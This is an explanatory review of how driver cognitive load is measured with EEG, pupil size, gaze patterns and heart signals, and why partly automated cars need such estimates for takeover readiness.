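# Estimating driver cognitive load from EEG, ECG, skin conductance and eye tracking in partly automated cars

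## What is driver cognitive load, and why would a partly automated car need to know it?

Driver cognitive load, or mental workload, is the share of a driver's limited mental capacity that current tasks are using. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from signals that change with it: the electrical activity of the brain (electroencephalography, EEG) and heart (electrocardiography, ECG), skin conductance, which rises with sweating (electrodermal activity, EDA), and eye movements and pupil size. A partly automated car would need this estimate because it steers and controls its own speed but still depends on a person who can take back control, sometimes within seconds.

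Hands-free driving systems are in ordinary use. Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reported in December 2026 that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise in five years. A driver using such a system on a motorway might be looking straight ahead, as the system requires, while discussing a contract over the car's speakers and working out how a revised price would affect the budget. The lane markings then run out at some roadworks, and a chime and a dashboard message signal that the driver must steer. A camera has recorded the driver's eyes on the road for the whole of the previous minute, but it has not recorded how much of the driver's mind was on the road or how long the driver will now need to make sense of the cones and a merging lorry.

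### Load and the states that resemble it

Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*, start from a common definition: workload is the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance in a task. They also express it as a ratio:

load = mental resources the task requires ÷ mental resources the person has available

Cognitive load varies with both the task and the driver. The contract call would probably load an accountant less than someone who seldom handles figures. *Driver Cognitive Load Classification based on Physiological Data*, by He, Risteska and colleagues, therefore separates taskload, which depends only on the task, from cognitive load, which also depends on the person and how much capacity that person gives to each task. An experimenter controls only taskload. When researchers train a computer to tell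 high load from low, their labels often record which task the driver was doing, and they infer the load from that.

Distraction is a diversion of attention from activities critical for safe driving to a competing activity. It can be visual, as when a driver looks down at a phone, or manual, auditory or cognitive. In *Are Electrodermal Activity-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction Robust*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) follow the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in defining cognitive distraction as the mental workload of a task that involves thinking about something unrelated to driving. Cognitive distraction is therefore one of several sources of load, which also rises when a driver concentrates on driving itself, in dense traffic or at a complicated junction. A measure of load alone cannot distinguish a driver absorbed in a phone call from one absorbed in a difficult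 merge, and only the phone call is a reason to worry about the driver's attention.

Drowsiness is a state between wakefulness and sleep, with reduced awareness and a strong urge to sleep. It differs from fatigue, which a break can relieve without sleep. Stress usually accompanies rising load, but a driver can also be stressed with little to think about, for instance just after a near miss. Arousal is the body's general level of activation, low in a drowsy person and high in a frightened one. It complicates measurement because the heart and sweat glands respond to arousal whatever its source. The 2021 survey by Halin and colleagues gives the example of a driver who brakes suddenly to avoid an accident. The driver's heart rate changes sharply, but the change can't be used to judge how drowsy the driver was. Similarly, a change in heart rate does not necessarily mean that cognitive load has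 changed.

### Limited capacity

In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a single pool of mental effort. Tasks draw on the pool in varying amounts, and what one task uses is not available to another. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, traces the path from that model to multiple resource theory, which replaces the single pool with several. The theory draws four distinctions:

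- perceiving and thinking, as against selecting and carrying out actions
- spatial material, as against verbal
- seeing, as against hearing
- within vision, focal vision, which reads text and recognises objects, as against ambient vision, which registers motion and orientation across the whole visual field.

Two tasks interfere more with each other the more of these resources they share.

A simple version of the model expresses this as a score from 0 to 8. Each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the pair scores another point for each of the four dimensions on which both tasks need the same resource. As a rough illustration, count watching the road as easy and the contract call as difficult. Both need perception and thought, which adds one point, but one is mainly visual and spatial and the other auditory and verbal, so the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the driver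 reads an equally difficult message on a screen instead, the tasks also compete for vision, and for focal vision in particular, which adds two points and raises the total to 6.

Horrey and Wickens tested a version of the model in a driving simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting a second task. Across the nine combinations, the model accounted for 98% of the variance in how well drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% in how well they did the second task. These percentages deserve some caution because they come from only nine conditions. The model largely failed to predict lane keeping, and Wickens gives two reasons. Ambient vision, which that version left out, lets drivers hold the lane while glancing down. Drivers also treated lane keeping as their main task and protected it. A driver can therefore stay in lane while having too little capacity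 left to respond to a hazard.

The theory compares combinations of tasks but does not supply a threshold for overload. Workload researchers use the term "red line" for the point at which demand exceeds capacity and performance breaks down, but they have no single scale of demand on which to place it. Physiological measures respond to demand both below and above the red line, and they generally do not distinguish which resources are in use. A load estimate would therefore not show whether the driver has the spare visual and spatial capacity that steering needs.

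### What the driver must do at Levels 2 and 3

The engineering standards body SAE International defines the usual scale of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), and partly automated driving covers Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International's version for the public, states that the person is driving whenever the feature is on, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering. The full standard defines supervising as monitoring the feature, responding when it does something inappropriate and completing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone (SAE International, 2021). The driver has to do this even without an alert. BlueCruise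 is a Level 2 system, so the driver on the phone had a duty to notice the roadworks before the chime.

At Level 3 the car does all of the driving under limited conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the person in the driver's seat may do something else. That person must stay ready to drive when the car issues a takeover request. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene", a term it uses only for Level 3. The car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must also respond to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. At Level 4 and above, the car can reach a safe state without help, so SAE regards monitoring the user as useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

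Cognitive load matters for different reasons at Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver who is thinking hard about something else may miss a hazard that the car gives no warning of. Level 3 systems are designed to let the driver do other things, so the main concern is takeover readiness, which is how quickly and how well the driver could resume driving if asked to now.

### The steps of a takeover

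In a takeover, the driver notices the request, looks at the road, understands the traffic situation, decides what to do, and then steers or brakes. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes much the same sequence and includes a stage in which the driver regains motor readiness, with hands and feet back in position. The driver on the phone may notice the request and look at the road almost at once, since the chime is loud and their eyes already point forward. Any delay would come in understanding the traffic they have been looking at. Experiments have to test whether high load does make takeovers worse.

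Takeover time runs from the request until the driver has fully taken over. The time budget is the time between the request and the automation reaching its limit. According to Hua and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that a budget of about 7 seconds may be acceptable and that budgets above 10 seconds tend to give the best takeovers. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 250 metres in 7 seconds and 360 in 10. One simulator study in their review found that drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged, and up to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control. The reviewers attribute this partly to the unpredictable timing of the disengagement. They conclude that there is no universally accepted safe takeover time, because the time needed depends on the road, the urgency and what the driver was doing. A load estimate might therefore help show when a fixed budget is too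 short for a particular driver.

### Too much load and too little

A phone call during roadworks may overload a driver, because the two together can demand more mental capacity than the driver has. Underload occurs when the task demands so little that the driver's attention drifts or drowsiness sets in. Watching a car steer itself competently for an hour can cause underload because it is monotonous, and monotony often brings on drowsiness.

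Spare mental capacity helps a driver only if the driver is awake and attending to the road. Hua and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.38% rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving. Resource theory alone would not predict trouble when a driver has capacity to spare. Wickens calls this the ideal state because the person has something left for unexpected events.

Researchers disagree about whether giving the driver something to do would help. Johns and colleagues, cited in the 2021 survey by Halin and colleagues, suggest that maintaining a certain level of load during automated driving could improve the transfer of control, though the survey adds that findings in this area sometimes contradict each other. Much of the work that Hua and colleagues review indicates instead that other activities take drivers "out of the loop", leaving them with poor awareness of what is happening around the car.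 However, one study in the same review found that continuing with another activity may help drivers build and maintain that awareness. Either way, a system that treated every low load reading as safe would misjudge a driver who was falling asleep.

### Why look to the body and the eyes

In manual driving, the way the car moves gives evidence of the driver's cognitive load. Under load, drivers tend to vary more in their lane position and to change how they move the steering wheel. In their 2021 survey, Halin and colleagues name these as the most sensitive vehicle-based measures. But when adaptive cruise control sets the speed, the speed reflects the controller's behaviour, and when the car also steers, so does lane position. At Level 2, both sources of evidence are lost while the driver remains responsible. This is the main argument for using body signals such as heartbeat and EEG, which can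 still be recorded when the car is steering.

The survey even calls driver-based measures "reliable indicators" in automated cars. That is too generous, because the survey also warns that drowsiness, fatigue, lighting and temperature influence the physiological measures it recommends for load. These measures can still be taken while the car is driving, but their reliability has to be shown separately.

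Today's driver monitoring systems rely mainly on a camera, which can track where the driver's head and eyes point and so catch a driver looking at a phone. But gaze direction does not show whether the driver is processing the scene. He et al. stress this gap because voice interfaces are making listening and speaking tasks more common in cars. These tasks leave the eyes free, yet simulator and road studies have found that the load they cause impairs visual scanning and driving. A camera that analyses the pattern of gaze can therefore detect some of the load that a simple eyes-on-road check misses.

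### How researchers impose and check load

To learn how a signal changes with cognitive load, researchers need to control the load, and the n-back task is the standard tool. In one common form, the driver hears a series of digits and, after each one, says the digit heard n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the series 4, 7, 1, 9, the driver says "4" after hearing 1 and "7" after hearing 9. In a 0-back task, the driver only repeats each digit. Raising n increases the demand on memory while the sounds and the speaking stay much the same, and the driver's eyes and hands stay free.

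Versions of the n-back task differ in how often drivers must answer. In a study by He and colleagues, 33 drivers listened to series of ten letters, about 2.5 seconds apart, and reported the number of matching pairs at the end of each series. A letter matched if it was the same as the previous letter in the 1-back version (PP), or the same as the letter two before it in the 2-back version (DTD). Speech can disturb breathing, heart and EEG signals, so asking for one answer per series may give cleaner recordings than asking for one per item.

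Mental arithmetic serves the same purpose. In the 2025 simulator experiment by Halin and colleagues, drivers added pairs of two-digit numbers aloud about three times a minute. Other researchers have had drivers count down from a three-digit number in steps of 27. All these tasks are much more regular than a real phone call and involve none of its emotion.

Researchers then check whether the task loaded the driver as intended. The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced a quicker alternative in 1992, a single rating of mental effort from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). Kanakapura Sriranga, Lu and Birrell (2023), in *A Systematic Review of In-Vehicle Physiological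 Indices and Sensor Technology*, point out that such scales assume people can recognise a rise in their own workload, and that ratings after a long task are often biased. Drivers also cannot fill in a questionnaire while driving.

The detection response task, specified in the international standard ISO 17488, measures cognitive load during the drive. Every three to five seconds, a small light comes on or a small motor vibrates against the skin, and the driver presses a button attached to a finger. Slow or missed responses indicate that other tasks have left the driver little spare capacity. The method works whether the person or the car is steering, but it uses some capacity itself, and few owners would tolerate it in everyday driving.

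The n-back level describes the task, NASA-TLX and the Paas scale record how the task felt to the driver, and the detection response task measures the driver's remaining capacity. A practised driver may find 2-back easy, and a driver who reports little effort may still miss the vibrations in the detection response task. Developers whose algorithm can recognise 2-back periods still have to show that it can recognise a driver with too little capacity to take over.

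## How does mental load show up in brain activity and in the eyes?

When the driver on the contract call starts working out the revised price, the rhythms of their brain activity shift and their pupils widen by a fraction of a millimetre. Researchers have found both changes many times in laboratories. Both are harder to detect in a car because speech, blinking, sunlight and the road ahead affect the same signals, often more than mental load does.

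### What the electrodes pick up

An EEG electrode on the scalp records voltages of a few tens of millionths of a volt. A single brain cell produces too little current to register there, so the recording reflects very large numbers of cells active in synchrony. EEG tracks changes within milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal, so one electrode shows only roughly where in the brain it arose.

The voltage fluctuates at many frequencies at once. Researchers group these frequencies into bands, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second: delta (below 4 Hz), theta (about 4 to 8 Hz), alpha (about 8 to 12 Hz), beta (about 13 to 30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz). Studies of mental load rely mostly on theta and alpha.

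Theta activity appears to be involved in working memory, executive control and focused attention, according to *EEG Theta Power Activity Reflects Workload among Army Combat Drivers*. Memory tasks such as n-back therefore tend to raise theta, especially over the front of the head. Alpha tends to fall as load rises, an effect that *The impact of multisensory integration and perceptual load in virtual reality settings* places over the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and rear of the brain. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* explains alpha as a sign that the brain is inhibiting sensory input. Alpha is high when a person relaxes with closed eyes and usually drops when there is more to take in.

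If that explanation is right, alpha need not always fall as mental load rises. A driver who tunes out the view to follow a voice on the phone might produce more alpha over the visual areas of the brain while working harder.

### From a voltage to a load index

A calculation called the Fourier transform breaks a stretch of signal into waves of different frequencies. From these, researchers obtain the power spectral density, S(f), which is the signal's power per hertz at each frequency f. Adding up the density between the bottom of a band (f₁) and the top (f₂) gives the power in that band:

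P = ∫ S(f) df, from f₁ to f₂

*High Cognitive Load Assessment in Drivers through Wireless Electroencephalography* (He, Donmez and colleagues, 2019) computed the density from overlapping stretches of 256 samples, each about 1.2 seconds long at 220 samples a second. It then averaged the band power over 25 seconds, the length of one n-back series. Its alpha band started at 7.5 Hz and its theta band ended at 8 Hz, so activity between those limits counted towards both. Other researchers draw the limits slightly differently, which makes exact comparison between studies difficult.

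If theta rises under load and alpha falls, dividing one by the other should make the change easier to see. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* defines a Task Load Index of this kind, which has nothing to do with the NASA questionnaire of the same name:

load index = theta power at Fz ÷ alpha power at Pz

Fz and Pz are standard electrode positions on the midline of the head, Fz above the forehead and Pz towards the back. The following numbers are invented and give power in microvolts squared (µV²). The first theta value would be an average density of 2 µV² per hertz multiplied by the 4 Hz width of the theta band.

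| Driver's state | Theta at Fz | Alpha at Pz | Load index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert, driving only | 8 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Alert, on the contract call | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Drowsy, no call | 15 | 18 | 0.83 |

The call raises theta by a quarter and lowers alpha by a quarter, which raises the index by two thirds. But a drowsy driver with little to think about can have the same index. *Mind the road*, a simulator study of manual and automated driving, found that frontal theta and parietal alpha both changed with time on task, consistent with earlier work in which both rose as drivers grew drowsy. Looking at the two bands separately would help distinguish the two cases, since alpha is below its starting level during the call and above it in the drowsy driver.

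Another index, called the engagement index, divides beta power by the sum of alpha and theta power, using four electrodes over the top and back of the head. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, it is unclear which of the two indices works better.

One advantage of EEG is speed. He and colleagues cite earlier work that needed only 5 seconds of signal, whereas a reliable figure for heart rate variability takes at least 2 to 5 minutes, which is too long for the driver approaching the roadworks.

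### How large and how consistent the EEG effects are

*EEG measures of cognitive workload* is a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 723 participants, across many kinds of task. It reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between high and low load divided by the spread of the measurements. Theta (g = 0.68) and beta (g = 0.50) rose with load, and alpha fell slightly (g = −0.25). The abstract reports the alpha effect as significant, but the printed confidence interval, −0.45 to 0.04, includes zero. The upper limit may be missing a minus sign.

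These effects are averages, and individual readings overlap a lot. As a rough guide, if readings at both levels of load follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a g of 0.68 means that a randomly chosen high-load reading shows more theta than a randomly chosen low-load reading about 68% of the time. For alpha, the expected difference would appear about 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing each person's readings with their own baseline can distinguish the two levels more reliably. The meta-analysis also found that results varied considerably between studies and that publication bias was possible, so the true averages may be smaller.

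Some of the variation comes from the task. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* cites an experiment in which high load lowered alpha but did not change theta when people memorised items, and raised theta but did not change alpha when they recognised them. *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates*, a 2025 multitasking experiment outside driving, found that theta rose only slightly with load (Cohen's d, a measure much like g, was 0.20) and that alpha was higher under load at three electrodes.

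Driving experiments have been no more consistent. In a simulator study by He and colleagues, 37 drivers followed another car at about 64 km/h, steering for themselves throughout. Each drove once with no extra task, once with the letter-counting version of 1-back and once with 2-back. Alpha power fell at each step, as expected. Between the drive with no task and the 2-back drive, it fell by about 38% (0.209 bels) at the left forehead electrode and about 53% (0.326 bels) at the right.

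Theta fell as well, by 0.113 and 0.159 bels (about 23% and 31%), although most earlier research predicted a rise. He and colleagues suggest that their drivers may have been more stressed than those in earlier experiments, since an n-back study by other researchers found that stress lowered frontal theta. They also mention the spoken task and the headband as possible causes. Eye movements add slow voltages at the forehead, and the same drivers moved their eyes less from side to side under load. That alone could have removed some power from the theta band, though the experiment did not test this.

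Because alpha fell further than theta, a theta-to-alpha ratio computed from these average falls would have risen by about 25% at the left electrode and 47% at the right. That rise would have matched expectations, so a researcher who looked only at the ratio would have missed the unexpected fall in theta.

He and colleagues also cite a simulator study by Lei and Roetting that found the full expected pattern of higher frontal theta and lower parietal alpha. Drivers in that study did an n-back task that they had to look at and answer by hand, so it added to their visual load as well as their memory load.

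Hussain, Young and Park (2021), in *Driving-Induced Neurological Biomarkers in an Advanced Driver-Assistance System*, compared driving with rest in 17 men with an average age of about 65. Frontal theta was 52% higher than at rest on city roads and 60% higher on an expressway, although the difference was not statistically significant. Frontal alpha was also higher, by 11% in the city and 9% on the expressway. Theta was higher on the expressway even though the drivers rated the city as more demanding. The paper should carry little weight because it reports correlation coefficients as low as −6.82, although a correlation cannot be below −1. Driving also differs from sitting still in much more than cognitive load.

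Age may also affect the theta response. *Neurophysiological Characteristics Associated with Driving Abilities in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, describes four EEG studies in simulators in which theta over the middle of the forehead responded more weakly in older drivers than in younger ones. A threshold set on young volunteers might therefore miss high load in an older driver.

Another approach is to measure the brain's response to a single event, such as a tone or a light. About a third of a second after an event that matters to the person, the EEG shows a peak called the P300. In work by Strayer and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, extra load delayed this peak when people sat at a computer, but the delay became unreliable in a simulator and on the road. The method also needs events whose exact times are known, and a car would have to interrupt the driver to supply them.

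### A research cap and a headband

A research cap has electrodes all over the scalp, 32 of them in some driving studies. The Muse, the consumer headband that He and colleagues used, has four electrodes, with two dry ones on the forehead (positions Fp1 and Fp2) and two behind the ears (TP9 and TP10). It is thin, wireless and comparatively cheap, and hair does not get in the way of the forehead electrodes.

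It has no electrode at Fz or Pz, however, so nobody can compute the Task Load Index from it as defined. It also has none over the parietal and visual areas, where alpha is strongest. The forehead sensors sit in front of and below the place where researchers usually look for theta, and that difference of a few centimetres may matter. *Mind the road* compared a grid of forehead sensors with a cap. How theta changed over time depended on whether the person or the car was driving, but only at the grid's forehead electrode and not at the cap's Fz electrode.

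In the experiment by He and colleagues the four electrodes became two, because the signals from behind the ears were too poor to use.

Forehead sensors also pick up strong artefacts, which are voltages that do not come from the brain. The front of the eyeball is electrically positive relative to the back, so blinks and eye movements produce voltage swings at the forehead that can be several times larger than the EEG. Much of their power is at low frequencies, in the delta and theta bands. Clenching the jaw adds muscle activity, mainly in the beta and gamma bands and especially near the temples and ears. Speech can cause both low-frequency swings and muscle activity, since it can shift the electrodes on the skin and uses the muscles of the jaw and face.

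With enough electrodes, researchers can remove some of the eye and muscle activity from an EEG recording. Hussain and colleagues recorded eye and muscle activity separately and used independent component analysis, which splits a recording into sources so that those resembling blinks or muscle activity can be subtracted. Even after this correction, recordings from 5 of their 23 volunteers were too noisy to use. In its usual form, independent component analysis cannot separate more sources than there are channels, so it can separate only a few in a headband recording.

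The drivers studied by He and colleagues answered only at the end of each n-back series, so the results do not show that the headband would work during the contract call, when the driver would be talking for perhaps half the time. *eDREAM Dataset* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2016) contains recordings from the 37 drivers, which other researchers can use to try better ways of cleaning the signal.

Results from people sitting at a desk are more encouraging. *An evaluation of mental workload with frontal EEG* (So, Wong and colleagues, 2017) recorded 20 people with a single wireless channel on the front of the head. Theta rose with difficulty in all four tasks: arithmetic, finger tapping, rotating shapes in the mind and telling words from non-words. *Decoding Chess Puzzle Play and Standard Cognitive Tasks for BCI* (Russell, Youkeles and colleagues, 2025) used a newer Muse headband during n-back,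 chess puzzles and other tasks. The headband distinguished levels of load within some tasks but not all. Cheap frontal sensors can evidently register load in a person who keeps fairly still, but drivers turn their heads, check mirrors and talk.

### Why effort widens the pupil

Two muscles in the iris control pupil size. A ring of muscle narrows the pupil in response to signals from the parasympathetic nervous system, which is dominant at rest. A second muscle widens it in response to signals from the sympathetic system, which readies the body for action. Mental effort acts on both muscles through the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases the chemical messenger noradrenaline. When these cells become more active, they strengthen the widening signal and weaken the narrowing one.

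The pupil begins to respond about 100 to 200 milliseconds after mental processing starts and recovers quickly when the processing ends, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026). *Mental fatigue in football*, a protocol for studying tired players, gives typical pupil diameters under controlled lighting as 3.5 to 4.5 mm in an alert person, about 5 mm under high load and 3 mm or less in mental fatigue.

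Laboratory evidence that mental load enlarges the pupils is strong. *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* repeated two earlier experiments with three difficulty levels of mental multiplication, and again harder problems produced larger pupils. Krejtz, Duchowski and colleagues (2018), in *Eye tracking cognitive load using pupil diameter and microsaccades with fixed gaze*, also distinguished easy from difficult arithmetic by the change in pupil size. Their participants stared at a fixed point throughout, which a driver cannot do.

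The effect in drivers is small but fairly consistent. In the experiment by He and colleagues, pupils widened by 0.11 mm from no task to 1-back and by another 0.12 mm at 2-back, a total of 0.23 mm (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30 mm). The readings were noisy, and the researchers had to discard 150 of the 444 data points. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, which tested 50 people wearing eye trackers in a simulator, also found larger pupils on complex stretches of road than on simple ones. *Heatmap-Based Method for Estimating Drivers' Cognitive Distraction* (Musabini and Chetitah, 2020) describes an earlier simulator experiment that detected load from pupil size during spoken dialogues, which are closer to the contract call than any n-back task is.

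Reviews agree that pupil size is among the better eye measures of mental load. In *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, 79% of the studies that examined pupil diameter found a significant difference between levels of load, compared with 73% for fixation duration and 71% for blink rate. These percentages show how often studies found an effect, not how large it was. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* likewise found that pupil size consistently increased with effort in games and simulations, while other eye measures varied with the task.

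Pupil size may not keep increasing with mental load. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* cites two experiments in which pupils were largest at medium difficulty and smaller when the task became very hard. In one, participants' ratings of their own workload kept rising. A moderate pupil size could therefore mean that a driver has an easy task or is overloaded. Fear and excitement also widen the pupil, for longer than a brief mental task does.

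### The light problem

The pupil mainly regulates how much light enters the eye. Its diameter can range from about 2 mm in bright light to 8 mm in darkness, a range about 25 times the change that He and colleagues measured with the 2-back task. A driver's pupils will therefore change size substantially when the car passes under a bridge or meets headlights at night, even if mental load stays the same.

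In the laboratory, researchers keep the lighting constant and subtract a baseline:

change in pupil size = diameter during the task − diameter just before it

Subtracting a driver's baseline pupil size corrects for some people having larger pupils than others, but it corrects for light only if the light stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver's pupil measures 4.0 mm before a phone call and that the call widens it by 0.2 mm. If the sun comes out at the same time and narrows it by 0.5 mm, the measured change is −0.3 mm, and the driver appears to have relaxed.

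Researchers can also measure the brightness of what the driver is looking at, predict the pupil size that this light would cause, and attribute the rest to load. The prediction has to account for the driver's age and the delay in the pupil's response. It also has to follow the driver's gaze, because glancing from a dark dashboard to a bright sky changes the light reaching the eyes even when the scene stays the same. This is manageable in a simulator, where researchers know the brightness of every part of the screen. On a road with trees and low sun, an error of a few per cent of the light response could be as large as the effect of the phone call.

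### Blinks, fixations and saccades

An adult blinks roughly 12 times a minute, for about a third of a second each time. Blink rate is easy to record, but load can raise or lower it. People hold back blinks when they need to keep watching something and blink more when their attention turns inward. The drivers studied by He and colleagues blinked about five times a minute more during the spoken n-back task than with no task, but no more at 2-back than at 1-back. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, drivers blinked less when the road scene was more complex. A laboratory experiment, *Eye Movements in Response to Pain-Related Feelings*, found that load changed pupils and fixations but not the number or length of blinks. If a driver talks on the phone while passing through roadworks, the call might raise the blink rate while the need to watch the cones might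 lower it.

Blink length is a weaker sign of load. In the systematic review, about 58% of the studies that examined it found shorter blinks at higher load. Long blinks are more useful for detecting drowsiness.

The eyes alternate between fixations, when they rest on one spot and take in detail, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* reports that thinking harder tends to produce longer and fewer fixations, while a crowded or fast-changing scene tends to produce shorter and more frequent ones. If this held generally, fixations could show whether a driver's load came from thinking or from the scene, which pupil size cannot.

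The paper's own results don't fit this distinction neatly. Drivers made fewer and longer fixations in its complex road scenes, which is the pattern for thinking, although their ratings mainly reflected how much there was to see. Some of the driving and flight simulator studies in the systematic review found that fixations became shorter as demand increased. Fixation length is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

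The evidence on saccades is contradictory. Musabini and Chetitah write that saccades become quicker and more random under high load, but Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, cite driving research in which saccades slowed with demand and distraction. Fatigue also affects saccades. *Mental fatigue measurement using eye metrics*, a systematic review, describes saccade speed as the most promising eye measure of mental fatigue.

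### The narrowing of gaze

Drivers who are thinking about something else tend to look more at the road straight ahead and less at mirrors, instruments and the roadside. Researchers call this gaze concentration. These drivers therefore look especially attentive when the camera systems in today's cars check whether their eyes are on the road.

One common gaze measure, percent road centre, is the share of gaze points that fall in an area around the driver's most frequent line of sight, for instance 20 degrees wide and 15 degrees high. Another, gaze dispersion, is the standard deviation of gaze position, usually calculated separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. In the experiment by He and colleagues, horizontal dispersion on the simulator screen fell by 2.0 cm from no task to the 1-back task and by another 0.8 cm from 1-back to 2-back. Vertical dispersion fell by 0.7 cm from no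 task to 1-back and did not change significantly from 1-back to 2-back.

The effect also appears on real roads. In *A Field Study Assessing Driving Performance, Visual Attention, Heart Rate*, Yang, Reimer and colleagues found that gaze concentration changed during both an n-back task and a task that required drivers to picture a clock face. Musabini and Chetitah had five men drive a 22-minute motorway route near Paris twice, the second time while playing word and memory games with a passenger. The drivers' gaze covered a smaller area on the second lap. The sample was small, and because the games were always on the second lap, some of the narrowing could have come from knowing the route.

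Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, at first found the opposite. In a simulator, 29 drivers each made six drives, three of them while solving spoken sums, and could switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked. Over whole stretches of motorway, percent road centre was lower with the sums (73.3%) than without (76.1%), and horizontal dispersion did not differ.

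The researchers then separated the seconds in which drivers were working on a sum from the gaps between sums. Horizontal dispersion was 6.6 to 7.3 degrees during the sums, depending on the traffic, and 8.1 to 8.4 degrees in the gaps. Vertical dispersion was also lower during the sums. Drivers concentrated their gaze for about 7 seconds at a time and then looked around more than usual, perhaps to catch up on what they had missed. Averaging over a minute mixes the two phases, which can hide the narrowing or even make gaze appear more dispersed. This problem would not show up with the n-back task, which keeps drivers busy continuously, but it might with a phone conversation, which has pauses.

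Bakhchina and colleagues studied a much larger group, 685 drivers, in a simulator. Among other measures they used gaze entropy, which expresses how spread out or unpredictable a driver's looking is. To compute the stationary form, researchers divide the view into areas and find the share of gaze, pᵢ, that falls in each:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In a hypothetical example, gaze split 50%, 25% and 25% between the road, mirrors and dashboard has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If load narrows the split to 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.92 bits. A second form, gaze transition entropy, measures how hard it is to predict where a driver will look next from where they are looking now.

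Participants drove in a city and on an empty highway, with and without an n-back task. Gaze measures were best at distinguishing the city from the highway, with an average accuracy of 0.82, and gaze transition entropy reached 0.95. NASA-TLX ratings were better suited to detecting the n-back task, with an average accuracy of 0.81 on the highway. A city gives drivers more places to look, so their eyes would move differently there even if the driving took no more thought. A system that judges load from gaze would therefore need to know the type of road.

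An estimate of load from eye movements would also need to account for how much of the driving the car was doing. In the experiment by Halin and colleagues, horizontal gaze dispersion averaged 8.7 degrees with cruise control off and 7.3 degrees with it on, about the same difference as between not doing sums and doing them. Drivers chose when to use cruise control, so they may have switched it on where there was less to look at. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that set the level of automation for the drivers. Fixations were longer and less frequent in highly automated driving than in manual driving, which usually indicates higher cognitive load, yet drivers rated their workload lowest when the car was doing the most.

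## How does mental load show up in the heart and the skin?

The heart and sweat glands respond to mental effort regardless of where the driver is looking or how bright the sky is, which avoids two problems with eye measures. When the driver on the contract call starts working out the revised price, their heart usually speeds up, the intervals between beats become more even and their palms sweat slightly more. But a fright or a warm cabin can cause similar changes, and talking alone can alter heart rhythm.

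### From the ECG to the beat interval

ECG electrodes on the chest record the voltage that spreads through the heart at each beat. The trace shows a small bump as the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike as the main pumping chambers do so, and a broader bump as those chambers reset. The top of the spike, called the R peak, is the easiest point for software to find. The time from one R peak to the next is the beat interval, and heart rate follows from it:

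heart rate (beats per minute) = 60,000 ÷ beat interval (milliseconds)

An interval of 800 milliseconds (ms) between heartbeats corresponds to 75 beats per minute. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) recommends sampling the ECG 1,000 times a second, which locates each R peak to within 1 ms. At 250 samples a second, the error can reach 4 ms. An error of this size hardly affects heart rate, but it matters for measures of variability because neighbouring intervals may differ by only 10 or 20 ms.

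### Why load speeds the heart and steadies it

The heart has its own pacemaker, and two sets of nerves adjust its pace. The vagus nerve, part of the parasympathetic system, slows the heart, while sympathetic nerves speed it up. Quigley and colleagues give the example of a typical 40-year-old at rest, whose heart would beat every 600 ms (100 beats per minute) without input from either. Sympathetic activity shortens the interval by 35 ms and vagal activity lengthens it by 280 ms, so the actual interval is 845 ms, or 71 beats per minute.

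Suppose that mental arithmetic weakens the vagal effect by 80 ms. The interval between heartbeats falls to 765 ms, and heart rate rises to 78 beats per minute. Stronger sympathetic activity could produce the same rise, so heart rate alone does not show which nerves responded. Sympathetic and vagal activity also don't always change in opposite directions. People can respond to the same task with different combinations of the two, sometimes with more activity in both.

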